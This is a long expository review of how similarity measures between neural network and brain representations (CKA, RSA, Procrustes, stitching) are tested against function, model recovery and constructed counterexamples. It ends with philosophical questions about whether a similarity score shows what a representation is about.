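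Grounding by prediction uses the networks' outputs as the ground truth for testing a similarity measure. For each dataset, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. Across the 45 possible pairs, they correlated each measure's scores with the difference in accuracy and, in a separate test, with the difference in outputs for individual items. A network's output depends on both its representation and the classifier applied to that representation, so a difference in output may not come from the representation.

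In grounding by design, the way researchers made the networks determines which representations should be more similar. Three tests use groups of networks trained differently, and a measure should give higher scores to two networks from the same group than to two from different groups. The groups differ in how much the researchers randomised the training labels, how reliably a shortcut (an artificial feature added to the training data) indicated the label, or how heavily the researchers altered the training data to make the networks robust. A fourth test compares layers within a network, where neighbouring layers should be more alike than distant ones. These tests are valid only if the networks learned what the design intended. Klabunde and colleagues checked the networks' behaviour, but two networks that behave identically may still work differently inside.

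The score for the three group tests is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair of networks within a group ranks above every pair between groups. With two groups of five networks, 20 of the 45 pairs are within a group, so a random ranking would score about 0.44. This chance level is lower when there are more groups.

The table shows results for the image network ResNet18, then for BERT. Jaccard similarity is closely related to mKNN, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of stimuli in at least one of the two neighbour lists.

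| Test (ResNet18 / BERT) | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.36 / −0.06 | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.06 / −0.23 | −0.11 / 0.17 |
| Output difference | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.24 / 0.40 | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.54 |
| Randomised labels | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.64 |
| Altered training data | 0.90 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.39 |
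| Layer order | 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.96 |

No measure did well throughout. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use for this purpose, did best for vision. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The correlations in the first two rows are noisy because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks and so, like the distances in an RDM, are not independent. A gap like the one between 0.36 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance.

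All four measures perfectly separated the image networks by how far they relied on shortcuts. The shortcuts in the ReSi test images were random, so this result shows that the measures can detect reliance on a shortcut when its geometry doesn't imitate that of the real categories. It is consistent with the finding of Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues that a network relying on a single pixel can match an ordinary one, because they placed their pixels to copy the distances between categories.

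Small choices in preparing the data also affected the scores. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale both representations to size 1. On BERT with randomised labels, the version with rescaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86. The overall size of the activity evidently carried information about how the networks had learned, which rescaling removed.

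Comparing one layer at a time may also miss differences in function. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers before scoring. They turn each layer's table of inner products into probabilities of stepping from one stimulus to another, multiply the resulting tables across layers, and compute CKA between the two networks' products. This raised the best rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 on the antonym challenge set and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the numerical one. On ReSi, the correlation with accuracy differences rose from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT but fell from 0.36 to 0.17 for ResNet18. For the language models, combining layers from across the whole network worked best on the accuracy test, while combining the deepest layers worked best on the test of individual outputs. Anyone applying the method to a new question would have to choose the layers without knowing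 which choice works best, so the improvement may be smaller in practice.

### Agreement on individual answers

Accuracy is a coarse description of behaviour. Two networks that each classify 90% of images correctly have an accuracy difference of zero, whether they fail on the same images or on unrelated ones. If their failures are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

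$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

It is 0 for the networks with unrelated failures and 1 for two that fail on exactly the same images.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, criticise earlier tests for relying mainly on task performance. They compared 19 vision networks on 20 datasets, including silhouettes, stylised pictures, faces and flowers. They trained a linear classifier on each network's internal states, mostly from the second-to-last layer, and compared the classifiers in pairs using several behavioural measures, including kappa and the pattern of confusions between categories. These behavioural measures mostly agreed with each other better than the representational measures did.

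Linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed most closely with the behavioural comparisons. Linear predictivity, which scores how well a ridge regression predicts one network's units from another's, agreed only moderately. When such a regression fits a brain area well, some neuroscientists infer that the area serves the goal the network was trained for. This result weakens that inference, because a regression can fit well between systems that behave differently.

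The networks in this study included randomly initialised versions of four architectures. Trained and untrained networks behave so differently that much of a measure's correlation with behaviour could come just from separating the two groups. CKA and Procrustes separated them well, while linear predictivity did not visibly separate them on the dataset that Bo and colleagues illustrate. Their ranking of measures may therefore be a poor guide to how well each measure detects finer differences between trained networks, where ReSi found that CKA performed much less well.

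### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching uses a network's own later layers in place of a probe. Researchers cut two trained networks, join the first part of one to the last part of the other with a small layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the network that supplied the last part, they usually conclude that the two representations are functionally similar.

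In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) show that this conclusion can be badly wrong. They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on small photographs and tried two ways of fitting the stitching layer. Task-loss matching trains it to make the combined network classify correctly. Direct matching fits it to reproduce the activity that the later layers normally receive, without using the labels. For each layer, they checked whether each method rated the layer itself as the most similar in its own network, and the corresponding layer as the most similar in a network with a different seed.

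| Measure (ResNet / transformer) | Same layer, same network | Corresponding layer, other network |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |
| Procrustes | 100% / 100% | 19% / 18% |
| PWCCA | 100% / 100% | 12.5% / 8.3% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% / 100% | 92.5% / 25% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| Task-loss matching | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |

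Task-loss matching scored many layers as less similar to themselves than to some other layer. (PWCCA's figures in the last column are exactly chance level for the ResNet's eight blocks and the transformer's twelve.) Balogh and Jelasity explained this result by training detectors to recognise abnormal activity at each layer. They found that task-loss matching often feeds the later layers patterns that they would never normally receive but that happen to produce the right answers. In those cases, high stitched accuracy shows that the later layers are easy to steer, and the two representations may still differ. Low stitched accuracy remains good evidence that the representations are functionally different.

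Balogh and Jelasity also repeated the sensitivity and specificity tests of Ding and colleagues on ResNets and vision transformers with three image datasets. Procrustes gave inconsistent results. When layers and seeds varied, its Spearman correlation with probe accuracy was 0.99 for ResNets trained on house numbers but indistinguishable from zero for transformers trained on the same images. The correlation for CKA stayed between 0.86 and 0.99 on this test.

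On the deletion test, CKA did at least as well as Procrustes for all the ResNets and worse for all the transformers. BERT is also a transformer, so the insensitivity that Ding and colleagues found may be worse in transformers. Direct matching judged by accuracy was the most consistent measure, with correlations of at least 0.86 on both tests, but it identified corresponding layers less reliably than CKA.

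### Does similar geometry guarantee similar function?

A network's representational geometry can change while its function stays the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) separates function from representation mathematically for deep linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums. In the simplest case, a two-layer network, multiplying one hidden unit's activity by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged.

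Stretching the second unit of the four-colour network in this way moves the network's responses to (0, 0), (0, 30), (4, 30) and (4, 0). Red was closest to orange and is now closest to blue. The new RDM correlates with the old one at only 0.01. CCA is unaffected by the stretching, so it still gives a perfect score.

Similar geometry does constrain function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) calls two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the task that the other lacks, and representationally similar if the same holds for information about the input. Representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity for any task that can be computed from the input. The reverse fails because networks can discard different irrelevant details. For example, two digit recognisers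 may both retain which digit was written, while one also retains the thickness of the strokes and the other their slant.

The proof has conditions:

- Each network must always respond to the same input in the same way.
- The correct answers must be a fixed function of the input.
- If the reader can use only certain transformations, such as rotations or linear maps, then applying two of them in a row must give another permitted one.
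- Permitted transformations must be able to turn each representation into the other without any loss.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires perfect similarity and researchers only find high similarity. The damaged layer with singular values 10 and 0 can reproduce 99% of the variance of the original (100/101), but it has lost everything that depended on the second direction. BERT in the deletion test is a real example of a model that lost function while its similarity score stayed high. A score below 1, however high, therefore doesn't guarantee equal performance on every task.

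Almudévar and Ortega tested imperfect matches with 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. The more similar two representations were, the more often a stitched network kept at least 95% of the original accuracy, and it almost always did when similarity was near perfect. The networks were tested on the image classification they had learned, which probably depends on large directions. A highly similar representation could still lack small directions that matter for another task. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely followed the share of variance in one representation that can be reproduced by rotating and rescaling the other (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), so the result applies approximately to those scores too.

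Many pairs also had high functional similarity and low representational similarity. Some of these may be artefacts, because the stitching layers were trained on the classification task, a method that Balogh and Jelasity found unreliable. The argument about discarded details doesn't depend on these pairs. The experiments covered only supervised image networks, included no transformers, and didn't compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones.

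If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference arises in the final classifier, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out. A measure that reports a near-perfect match at every layer has then missed the difference in representations. But the survey also warns that representational and functional measures can't in general be expected to correlate, so a low correlation on a benchmark doesn't always mean the measure is flawed. It may be responding correctly to differences that don't affect the chosen task.

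### Function depends on the chosen task

All these tests define function by a probe, task or set of outputs that the researcher chose, and the result depends on that choice. Ding and colleagues found that CKA was the best of three measures when layers varied and the worst when components were removed, even though both tests included sentiment probes. A measure that is valid for claims about which layers correspond may therefore be invalid for claims about whether a layer has lost information.

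A probe may also find information that the network never uses. Suppose the later layers ignore the small direction in the example with singular values 10 and 1. Removing that direction would lower a probe's accuracy but leave the network's behavior unchanged, so CKA's insensitivity to the change would be appropriate. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* disables groups of units, records how much the network's own performance drops, and tests whether similarity measures track that drop. Prince (2024) argues in *Representation with a Capital 'r'* that RSA and regression-based comparisons capture functional correspondence poorly, and proposes instead to state explicitly how a later stage reads the representation and then test that account by intervening on the system.

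Ding and colleagues argue against ignoring geometry and defining the dissimilarity of two networks as their difference on a few tasks, because a handful of tasks will miss differences nobody thought to test. With their fine-tuned networks, a test on ordinary sentence pairs would have missed differences in how the networks handled misleading pairs, but the geometry contained signs of them. They propose validating measures against a wide range of functions and trusting those that do well on most of them. ReSi has since applied a wider range, and no measure passed.

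Good results for RSA on film reviews or photographs wouldn't show that it can detect what a language model has learned about colour. For the model whose states for colour words correlate at 0.6 with people's judgments, a relevant test would use many versions of the model, trained from different seeds and with different components deleted, and measure how well each can pick the closer of two hues to a third. RSA is suitable for a claim about hue if its scores are lower for versions that do worse on this task, but not for versions that differ only in other abilities. If the scores stay near 0.6 even when the model's ability to compare hues falls sharply, the original score isn't evidence of that ability.

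## Tests with a known answer: recovering the right model and constructing false matches

Researchers can test a similarity score on data whose source they know. In a model recovery test, they generate data from one of the candidate models, score every candidate, and check whether the true source ranks first. In the reverse test, they construct a representation that gets a high score, then check whether it contains the information people would infer from that score.

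### How model recovery works

A recovery test imitates a planned experiment, with a model in place of the brain or the person:

1. Pick one of the candidate models as the source and show it the experiment's stimuli.
2. Record its activity or its choices. Keep only as many units as the electrodes or scanner would capture, and add noise until the data are as unreliable as real data.
3. Score all the candidates against these data, including the source, exactly as in the real study.
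4. Repeat with fresh noise and stimuli, and with every other candidate as the source.
5. Count how often the source gets the highest score.

This share is the recovery accuracy. With 20 candidates, guessing would give 5%. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, describe recovery accuracy as an extension of statistical power to more than two competing models.

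The simulated scores also help interpret a real score. Suppose the best of 20 language models correlates at 0.6 with people's colour judgments. If the true source typically scores 0.62 in the simulations and wrong models score 0.30, then 0.6 is about what the right model would get. But if the true source scores 0.75 and wrong models score 0.70, then 0.6 is lower than expected even for a wrong model. A noise ceiling doesn't show how close the wrong models come, because it estimates only the true model's score.

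### Recovering an architecture without noise

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced brain recordings with the activity of six image networks: the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The candidate models had the same six architectures. Each candidate had a different random seed from the network it was compared with, even when the two shared an architecture, except that the MLP-Mixer was compared with an exact copy of itself. The stimuli were 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They sampled 3,000 units per layer, many more than the few hundred neurons in a typical experiment, and added no noise, so their results are an upper limit on what real recordings would allow.

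With ridge regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher in several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, so a researcher studying an unknown system would have concluded that it had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

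The brain is never one of the candidate models, so Han and colleagues also ran a test that left out the true source. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three other target networks to see whether the family matching the target scored higher. The difference between families was not significant in 15 of the target layers with CKA and in 10 with regression. CKA's advantage in identifying an exact architecture therefore didn't extend to identifying whether a system uses convolution or attention, a broader question that is closer to what neuroscientists want to know.

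Photographs and synthetic objects separated the architectures better than pictures of textures and noise did. But there were only 135 texture and noise pictures, compared with at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds. With 135 stimuli and 3,000 isotropic units, the chance level of raw CKA would be about 0.96, so the right model could score at most about 0.04 above chance. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of pictures rather than their content.

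AlexNet predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. If a model with the right architecture but a different seed would score no higher on the brain recordings than AlexNet does, regression scores of this kind leave almost no room to detect a better model.

### Recovery with simulated scanner noise

Schütt and colleagues simulated more realistic data. They generated it from one layer of AlexNet and used all 12 of the network's processing steps as candidate models. Each simulated voxel averaged the activity of nearby units, and every simulated person had different voxels. The researchers then blurred the signals over time as blood flow does, added noise that was correlated across time and space, and analysed the result like an ordinary fMRI study, using RSA without fitted weights.

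At the 5% level, some wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in 1.5% of cases. When the true layer was compared only with its strongest rival, the rate was 0.7%, and with the corrected bootstrap over both subjects and stimuli it was 0.3%. These rates can't be converted into recovery accuracy because they exclude cases where the true layer lost by a margin that wasn't significant. Schütt and colleagues note that the rates would be higher if the candidates were more alike.

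They also ran recovery tests on real recordings, with brain areas in place of models. They drew small samples of data from one area and checked whether RSA could identify which area they came from. For fMRI data from five people, RSA identified the area with at least about 30 images and 16 scanning runs. It also did so for six areas of mouse visual cortex when they used all the data.

### What happens when every model can adjust its weights

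Researchers often let each model adapt to the data before scoring it, because a network might have all the right features in the wrong proportions, and a fixed comparison would penalise it for that. Avitan and Golan tested how this flexibility affects recovery of the right model. They used a dataset of millions of choices about 1,854 photographs of objects, in which people saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out.

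A model predicts these choices from the inner products between its responses. Given a matrix of responses $X$ and a matrix of weights $W$, the similarities and the probability that photograph $a$ is the odd one out are

$$S=XWW^{\top}X^{\top},\qquad p(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are very similar to each other, $a$ is probably the odd one out. In a fixed evaluation, $W$ leaves the responses unchanged, while in the most flexible one, the researcher fits every entry of $W$, which is more than a million weights for a layer of 1,024 units. The temperature $T$ sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan adjusted it so that simulated answers were as inconsistent as those of people, who match the majority of other people 67.8% of the time.

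They fitted 20 image networks to the human choices, generated artificial choices from each, and tested how well all 20 predicted them after fitting new weights from scratch. They ran 600 simulations at each dataset size. The source network predicted best in below 20% of simulations with a few thousand choices, below 50% with 100,000, and still below 80% with 4.2 million. Adding ten more candidates lowered the maximum to about 70%. Even the type of training objective was hard to identify, since the best predictor in the larger set shared it with the source in only 73.7% of simulations.

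The errors favoured certain models. CLIP ResNet-50, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, often had the highest accuracy even when another network had generated the data. It also had the highest accuracy on the real human choices, but this bias makes that result weaker evidence that it is the closest model to people. However, every generating network had already been fitted to human choices, so a model that really is closest to people would have an advantage in predicting data from all of them.

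### Why fitting raises scores and blurs differences

The accuracy of five of the 20 networks on the real human choices shows both effects. Guessing would give 33%.

| Network | No fitting | One weight per unit | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.7% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

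Across all 20 networks, fitting raised the average from 43% to 55% and narrowed the gap between best and worst from 17 percentage points to 9. Ten of the networks ended up between 55.2% and 56.5%, a range less than a quarter as wide as before fitting.

Scores rise because the fit can leave the responses unchanged and, with enough data, changes them only where that improves the predictions. The differences shrink because every network is fitted to the same target. In an extreme case, the RDMs of the four-colour network and its stretched version correlate at only 0.01, but a weight of 0.1 on the stretched unit makes the two networks identical, so they get the same score once weights are fitted. In general, two representations that differ only by an invertible linear change have the same best fit, as they do under CCA. Among the 20 networks, RDMs typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting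 and much more strongly afterwards.

Testing on new stimuli prevents a model from gaining by fitting noise, but it doesn't restore the real differences between models that the weights remove. Recovery also didn't improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 dimensions, which gave them all the same number of weights, so the number of weights wasn't the cause. Sources were harder to recover if fitting had changed their geometry a lot or if their fitted responses spread over many dimensions.

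### How much fitting to allow

Less fitting made recovery more accurate but made the networks worse at predicting people. Avitan and Golan matched the two stages, so when the candidates had no fitted weights, neither did the source. Evaluating without fitted weights was therefore always consistent with how the data were generated, which might not be true in a real experiment, so the recovery result doesn't show that researchers should never fit weights.

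Schütt and colleagues also simulated that situation, assuming that a researcher doesn't know how large an area each voxel averages over. When the analysis used fixed models that ignored the averaging, it systematically selected the wrong layer of AlexNet. It still distinguished the layers well when it used flexible models, which were fitted either by selecting one of several voxel sizes or by mixing four basic RDMs. These models had only a few adjustable quantities, most describing the scanner. Fitting a million weights to the network's own features is much harder to justify, because the fit can change what the researcher wants to test.

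Testing on other kinds of stimuli can also expose a model that fits well but is wrong. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit. An automated search guided by a language model found models with state-of-the-art accuracy on ordinary test data, but these models failed on stimuli of a different kind. Building knowledge of the circuit's structure into the search was enough to recover the mechanism.

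### Changing CKA without changing the output

Recovery tests measure how often a score is wrong in typical cases, and constructed counterexamples show how large the error can be. CKA, for instance, can drop sharply even when the network's function hasn't changed.

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units of variance 1 and responds to 1,000 stimuli. A typical response lies at a distance of 10 from the centre. Moving the response to one stimulus in a direction that the next layer ignores leaves the network's output unchanged for all 1,000 stimuli. But moving it by 100 lowers CKA between the layer's original and altered responses from 1 to about 0.68, and moving it by 1,000 lowers CKA to about 0.02. CKA compares squared quantities, so one extreme response can outweigh the other 999.

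MohammadReza Davari and colleagues studied such changes in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) and could often alter CKA a great deal while hardly altering what a network did. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence of a difference in function unless the researcher has checked for extreme responses.

### Optimising noise towards a high score

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the opposite error, a high score without the relevant information. The researchers started from random numbers, repeatedly adjusted them to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, and tested at each stage how well a linear classifier could read a task variable from them. In two of the five datasets, for example, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either colour or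 motion. The task variable was which of the two mattered on that trial.

A score counted as good once the classifier could extract 90% of the information available in the real recordings. For recordings from the prefrontal cortex, this threshold ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on which of six measures the researchers had optimised. It also varied between datasets. With angular Procrustes, which is Procrustes distance rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, the threshold was about 0.5 for the prefrontal recordings but about 0.8 for recordings from the frontal eye field.

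In the frontal eye field data, noise optimised to score highly on CKA or unpenalised regression never contained as much information about the task as the recordings did, even at scores close to 1. The same was true of penalised regression tested on new experimental conditions, at some penalty strengths. Cloos and colleagues conclude that no single threshold marks a good score.

### The same damage on three scales

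The optimised noise matched the recordings' largest principal components first, and CKA could get close to 1 before the small ones appeared. The reason is the squaring that also makes CKA overlook deleted components. Suppose a researcher replaces the activity along one principal component, $k$, with noise of the same variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

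NBS is the normalized Bures similarity. It is 1 minus half the squared Procrustes distance between representations of size 1. The angular Procrustes score is $1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$. For five components with 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variance, the scores are:

| Component replaced by noise | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 10% of the variance | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
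| The one with 20% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| The one with 50% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A reader who sees 0.97 in one paper and 0.71 in another might think the first model is much better, when both could have lost the same thing. The order can also reverse, because CKA is the lowest of the three if the largest component is wrong.

Some of this disagreement arises only because the measures use different scales. NBS and angular Procrustes have different thresholds but always rank models in the same order, because each can be calculated from the other. CKA and Procrustes, however, can rank models differently. Cloos and colleagues optimised both at once for the frontal eye field data, aiming for different combinations of scores. A high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. This fits the formulas, since an angular Procrustes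 score of 0.9 requires an NBS of 0.988, and a sizeable missing component would usually push NBS below that.

### Do trained networks resemble the constructed cases?

These counterexamples show that a high score doesn't guarantee the information is present, but they don't show how common such errors are in practice. They were made by turning noise into a copy of brain recordings, and nobody trains a network that way. If a network has learned to recognise objects and matches the main components of a brain's response to photographs, it may well match some smaller ones too, because both systems process the same images.

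Some features of the constructed cases, however, occur in trained networks. Language models can produce a few extreme activations, and Shi and colleagues found that clipping them reversed a trend in similarity with model size. The neglect of small components also doesn't depend on the optimised noise. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance along each component, they got nearly the same order and thresholds, so the effect should appear wherever a few directions dominate the activity. They also compared the recordings with recurrent networks trained on the monkeys' task. The choice of measure changed which networks appeared most similar to the brain, and even whether the networks beat simple baselines made from altered recordings.

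Researchers also optimise scores without meaning to. Choosing the best of many layers, fitting weights, and searching for architectures that match brain data all select for a high score, as optimising noise does, though with far less freedom. The more of this selection a study involves, the less it can defend its scores by saying that its networks came from ordinary training.

The thresholds depend on the optimisation method as well as the measure, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. The optimisation did not penalise encoding the task variable, so a representation designed to leave it out could probably score above the threshold without encoding it. A model that exceeds the threshold has scored as high as optimised noise that encoded the variable, but finding out whether the model also encodes it requires a classifier trained on the model's own activity.

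## From a calibrated score to a claim about content

A researcher whose similarity score has passed every kind of check might argue as follows:

1. The score exceeds the permutation null.
2. It exceeds the scores of untrained networks and of simple features of the stimuli.
3. It approaches the noise ceiling.
4. The measure tracks differences in function.
5. Therefore the system represents the domain.

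Each premise removes some rival explanations of the score and leaves others standing:

| Premise | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the null | Luck in the pairing, and the boost from many effective dimensions | Anything that varies along with the domain, such as word frequency |
| Exceeds the baselines | Architecture, similarity in the inputs, known confounds | Confounds that nobody tested |
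| Approaches the ceiling | A match with only a small part of the repeatable structure | Other models that come equally close on the same stimuli |
| Tracks function | A score that stays high whatever a reader could extract | Information that the system contains but never uses |

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose one layer of a language model arranges colour words just as people arrange colours, but every later layer ignores the arrangement. All four premises could still be true, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Even a perfect match has this limit. Schütt and colleagues explain that, if the noise is equally strong in all directions, the full table of distances shows what information any linear reader could extract. The table doesn't show whether anything extracts it.

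The third premise isn't necessary either. A colour-blind person's states match ordinary colour space imperfectly, but they are still about colour. Most philosophers hold that a representation must be able to be wrong, and a system that makes systematic errors will score below the ceiling. A score near the ceiling is therefore better evidence that a system has the structure of a domain than that it represents the domain.

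A score also supports claims only about the relation it compares. Shi and colleagues order similarity criteria by strength and show that neighbour sets and spanning trees are on separate branches of this ordering, so two systems can agree perfectly on one but not the other.

### Newman's problem

Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unobserved physical world. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it has the right number of members. For example, if we number eighteen pebbles and eighteen colours, we can define the "separation" of two pebbles as the perceived difference between the two colours with the same numbers. Under this relation, the pebbles have exactly the same structure as the colours. So if you know only that some relation among the pebbles has this structure, all you know about them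 is that there are eighteen.

The same trick works on the states of a network if a researcher may choose both which state goes with which colour and which relation among the states to compare. An RSA study removes the first choice by pairing the state that the word "red" evokes with red before anyone looks at the distances. With eighteen colours there are about 6.4 quadrillion possible pairings, and the permutation test estimates how many of them would match as well as this one. If few would, the study has discovered something real about the states.

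The researcher still has some freedom to choose the relation, however, through the layer, the distance measure and any fitted weights. Fitted weights give the most freedom. If a model represents eighteen words with 1,024 units each, and the eighteen patterns are linearly independent, some weighted combination of the units will place the words exactly where the colours lie in colour space, and another will place them in alphabetical order. Such a fit is evidence only if it also works on words that were not used in the fitting.

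Another approach withholds the pairing. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, 2026) compared sixteen networks with people's judgments of colour similarity, using both RSA and unsupervised Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment searches for the pairing that makes two sets of distances agree best. If it recovers the right pairing, the distances alone are enough to tell the colours apart. It can't do so for a symmetric arrangement, such as the four-colour rectangle, which fits itself equally well in four ways. The results suggested that CLIP came closest to the fine geometry of the human judgments.

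Fixing the pairing doesn't solve a deeper part of Newman's problem. The researcher pairs the state for "red" with red because English speakers use the word that way. Since the researcher assumes this link between the state and the colour when computing the similarity score, the score can't explain what makes the state about red.

### Content as position in a space

On Churchland's view, no further link is needed, because a state's meaning is just its position among the other states. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, traces RSA to this view and points out that if content belonged to individual units instead, no two networks could share content.

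Unrelated domains can have the same shape. Language models arrange the twelve months in a ring, and twelve evenly spaced hues also form a ring. If a researcher pairs January with red, February with orange and so on, the two sets of distances could match almost perfectly, but the match would not show that the model's state for January represents red.

Churchland could reply that twelve states are too few. January is also close to "snow" and "winter", and red to "blood" and "paint", so the match should disappear once the comparison includes the rest of each space. That is probably true, but including the rest makes the content of every state depend on all the others. Fodor and Lepore had long objected to such theories because two people with different beliefs would then never mean exactly the same thing. Churchland was willing to settle for similar meanings, but the degree of similarity depends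 on which stimuli are compared. Fodor and Lepore's example of the dog also shows that the same position can mean different things to two people.

Despite this objection, position can still bear on content, since a state nearer to "green" than to "orange" would be a poor candidate for representing red. But position alone doesn't settle which domain a set of states is about, so the argument from a similarity score to a claim about content needs at least one more premise.

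### The system must exploit the resemblance

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* that a resemblance contributes to content only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must respond to the relation among its states, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter for what the system does.

Place cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. Shea argues that rats use these connections to plan routes, so the relation between two cells represents the distance between two places. Honeybees, by contrast, don't exploit the resemblance between their waggle dances and the locations of nectar. A longer dance indicates a more distant source, so the set of dances resembles the set of locations, but a bee uses one dance at a time to decide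 where to fly and never compares two.

Shea's requirement answers the rest of Newman's problem, because the invented "separation" of the pebbles affects nothing. It also raises the standard for claims about colour in language models. A model exploits the distances between its states for colour words if it compares those states to decide whether red or blue is closer to orange. But if it uses the states only to predict the next word, it might use each one separately, as bees use dances. The states could still be arranged in something like colour space, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar states.

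Theories that base content on causes rather than resemblance avoid this problem. On those theories, a state can represent red because it reliably occurs in response to red things. In a text-only model, the causal link can be indirect, through text produced by writers who saw red things. The state's distance from the state for orange, and therefore the similarity score, may then be irrelevant to what it represents.

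### What RSA shows about vehicles

*Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging* (Roskies, 2021) separates the content of a representation from its vehicle, the physical state that carries it. Roskies argues that brain states count as representations only if they belong to a system whose function is to carry information, the organism uses them, and they can misrepresent. RSA shows how candidate vehicles relate to each other and allows comparisons with a model or a domain, but it doesn't show that the brain uses those vehicles.

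fMRI leaves a further gap, because one voxel contains millions of neurons and the patterns analysed are only stand-ins for the patterns of activity that might carry content. Roskies calls these stand-ins proxy vehicles and regards the representations inferred from them as provisional. Analysis choices can also change the geometry. Kieval describes RDMs of the human inferior temporal cortex in which the division between faces and bodies becomes almost invisible when the analysis includes 10,000 voxels instead of a smaller, more responsive set.

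An artificial network doesn't have this measurement gap, because a researcher can record every unit. But the researcher still has to choose which activations make up the state for "dark green", a phrase of two or more tokens in a model with dozens of layers. The chosen activations can also be ones that later layers never use.

### One function, many geometries

Because function doesn't determine geometry, the fact that a system can do something with colours doesn't show how it arranges them. Stretching one unit of the four-colour network without changing its output was a special case of a freedom that Braun and colleagues analyse in linear networks with one hidden layer. If $W_1$ contains the weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ the weights out of it, then for any invertible matrix $Q$,

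$$\hat y=W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

The output $\hat y$ stays the same for every input $x$, while the hidden states change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$. Braun and colleagues describe every set of weights that solves a given task optimally, including solutions this equation doesn't cover. They find that most of these solutions allow almost any hidden geometry. In one network that had learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant.

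Either of two extra constraints makes the table of similarities unique. If the hidden responses and outgoing weights must be as small as possible, the similarities follow the hierarchy. If all the weights must be as small as possible, the similarities reflect a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. When Braun and colleagues let the weights of unconstrained networks drift without changing the function, RSA scores between the networks fluctuated unpredictably, while scores between constrained networks stayed fixed. But networks under different constraints matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function.

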